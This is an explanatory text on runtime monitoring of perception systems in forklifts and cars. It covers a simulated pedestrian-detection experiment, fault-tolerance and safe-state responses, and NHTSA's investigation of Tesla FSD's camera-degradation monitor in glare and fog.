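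Detecting an error prevents harm only if the response works. If the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous misses and the back-up prevents a collision in 90% of the cases it catches, 19% of the danger remains, about a fivefold reduction.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At ten images per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000 stops the forklift needlessly about every 17 minutes. An operator who loses that much time will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

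### A monitoring experiment with simulated pedestrians

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that checks an object detector's outputs. They wrote a safety rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turned the rule into a monitoring program. The rule applied to any object classed as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car. While the object remained in that area, the detector had to report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

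The detector, a YOLOv4 network, ran in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs, the detector failed to meet the requirement and gave no warning. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

In one run, the car turned into low sun and the detector missed a visible pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking at close range had disappeared from the detector's output. The monitor missed two failures in which the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, because its rule covered only objects classed as pedestrians.

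Yang and Wang propose closing this gap with a rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. The rule works in a simulator, where the true class of every object is available. On a road, the monitor would need the object's true class, which is what the detector got wrong. A separate sensor could provide that information, but another rule about the same output could not.

The 93.5% figure probably overstates how much danger the monitor removes. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. In one such run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images, but the detector never lost the pedestrian. Flagging this run raised the score but may not have prevented a collision. In the two runs that the monitor missed, however, the detector did not recognise the pedestrians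 at all.

The sample is also small, with 31 failures, so the true detection rate could be as low as 79% at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary runs.

### Tolerating a fault or moving to a safe state

After a monitor detects a problem, the machine can either keep working in some form or give up its task. Poretschkin and colleagues call the first option *fault tolerance* and reserve it for isolated or short failures with manageable risk. If the risk is not manageable or the fault persists, the machine has to move to a safe state, where limiting damage takes priority over the task.

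For example, a car that can no longer locate an object reliably may ignore the uncertain detections for a moment if the last known distance was large enough for its speed. Otherwise it should brake. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop. If a stationary object was last 60 metres away, one second without a reliable position still leaves 46 metres. If it was 30 metres away, only 16 metres would be left, so the car has to brake immediately.

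The catalogue asks developers to pair every detection mechanism with a response in a table. For the forklift, it might contain these entries.

| Detected problem | Response | Type | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's position is missing from two images | Use the last known position | Fault tolerance | The position returns, or 0.2 seconds have passed |
| The aisle is too dark for the camera | Creep forward using the laser scanner | Fault tolerance | The light returns |
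| The camera and scanner disagree about a clear path | Stop | Safe state | A worker resets the forklift |

Developers must specify how quickly each response has to take effect. If the response is to enter a safe state, they must also specify how much damage is acceptable before the machine reaches it. They then deliberately trigger the detection mechanisms to test whether the responses follow, and test the complete machine in its real surroundings before it goes into service. Where a person could get hurt, the machine needs a stop function that overrides all other functions and stays active until someone explicitly resets it. If two detection methods are meant to complement each other, developers must document that the methods are only weakly correlated. This requirement addresses common-cause failure, but the catalogue sets no threshold, so developers decide how weak the correlation must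 be.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A robot vacuum cleaner reaches a safe state when it switches off. A moving driverless car may instead need to slow down gradually and send warning signals. Poretschkin and colleagues caution that a sudden shutdown can itself be hazardous. If a proposed safe state could cause damage, developers have to compare it with alternatives and choose the least damaging one.

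Stopping in traffic can be dangerous, as two fatal crashes in October 2025 show. Popa (2026) relays findings by the news site Electrek in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. On 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway at about 9.25 in the evening, and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on an Arizona motorway shortly after three in the morning, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both drivers died. A driver assistance system was verifiably engaged in both cars, but Tesla blacked out the crash narratives in its reports to the regulator, so outsiders cannot tell why the cars stopped or whether the system stopped them as a precaution.

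If a driver approaching at 110 km/h realises only at 60 metres that the car ahead is stationary, their car travels 46 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time. Hard braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 14 metres still results in a collision at about 98 km/h.

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses that a monitor can trigger. A *fail-safe* system stops or otherwise moves to a state of minimal risk, a *fail-degraded* one continues with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed, and a *fail-operational* one switches to a redundant component. A car that has to reach the hard shoulder after its main camera fails must be fail-operational, so it needs sensors and a controller that the failure has not affected. Many driver assistance systems avoid the expense of this redundancy by using the driver as the back-up.

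### Tesla's monitor for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also installed a *degradation detection system* by software update. This monitor is supposed to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras and to warn the driver, who serves as the back-up.

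A pedestrian's death near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 led to a US investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system. According to Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, two vehicles had collided and blocked a motorway lane just after 5 p.m. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help with the traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the helpers, a 71-year-old woman, who died. The police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

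If the low sun also impaired the cameras, it was a common cause, since glare can blind the driver just when the cameras fail and the driver has to take over. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar would have coped, since glare and fog hardly affect it. It also quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who said that radar was switched off because it had made the combined signal noisier. Radar would have removed glare as a common cause, but it might not have prevented this death, because the Toyota was stationary and, as BMW's engineers noted, radar has trouble telling stationary objects from the background.

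The US regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and four crashes in which FSD was engaged and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. Tesla had reported the crashes under an order that applies to all carmakers, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). At that stage NHTSA described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

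On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, which according to Jalopnik is often the last step before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles, now including models up to 2026, and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA now alleges, more specifically than before, that the degradation detection system fails to detect that poor visibility has impaired the cameras and fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

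Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the Rimrock crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" could mean only that a warning would have come earlier.

The estimate does not measure how often the monitor works, because all nine cases are crashes, which excludes every occasion when a driver took over in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, but its concern covers both the original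 and updated systems.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests covering the whole chain from the error to the driver's response (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked how much time passes between the view becoming obscured, its detection, the alert and FSD disengaging. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The alert's design matters because detecting glare in time is of little use if the driver does not notice the alert.

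The letter also shows that Tesla's monitor is probably a trained model. NHTSA requests the training, validation and test data for two functions called "Vision Failsafe", the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct and false detections. If those examples were scarce, the monitor could have the same gaps as the driving software it is supposed to check. NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more real hazards to go undetected. It wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

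Tesla instructs drivers in its owner's manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, noted this in a 2025 message to the company and expressed concern that public statements by Tesla conflicted with it. Musk, for example, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The agency has asked for the technical evidence.

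Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with Tesla's estimate of about 699,000 miles for all US traffic. The closer comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, which average about 2.1 million miles, so the distance with FSD is roughly two and a half times as long. Both comparisons average over all conditions, so they could hide poor performance by FSD in the small share of driving with heavy glare or fog.

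Tesla's detailed reply to the allegation is not public. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers on reduced visibility confidential because their release would help competitors. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were either redacted or requests for redaction.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the crash data and the material on "Radar Saves Us". The August deadline still applied to the questions about the alert's colour and the training data of the "Vision Failsafe" functions. In its documents up to then, NHTSA describes an alleged defect but does not conclude that one exists.
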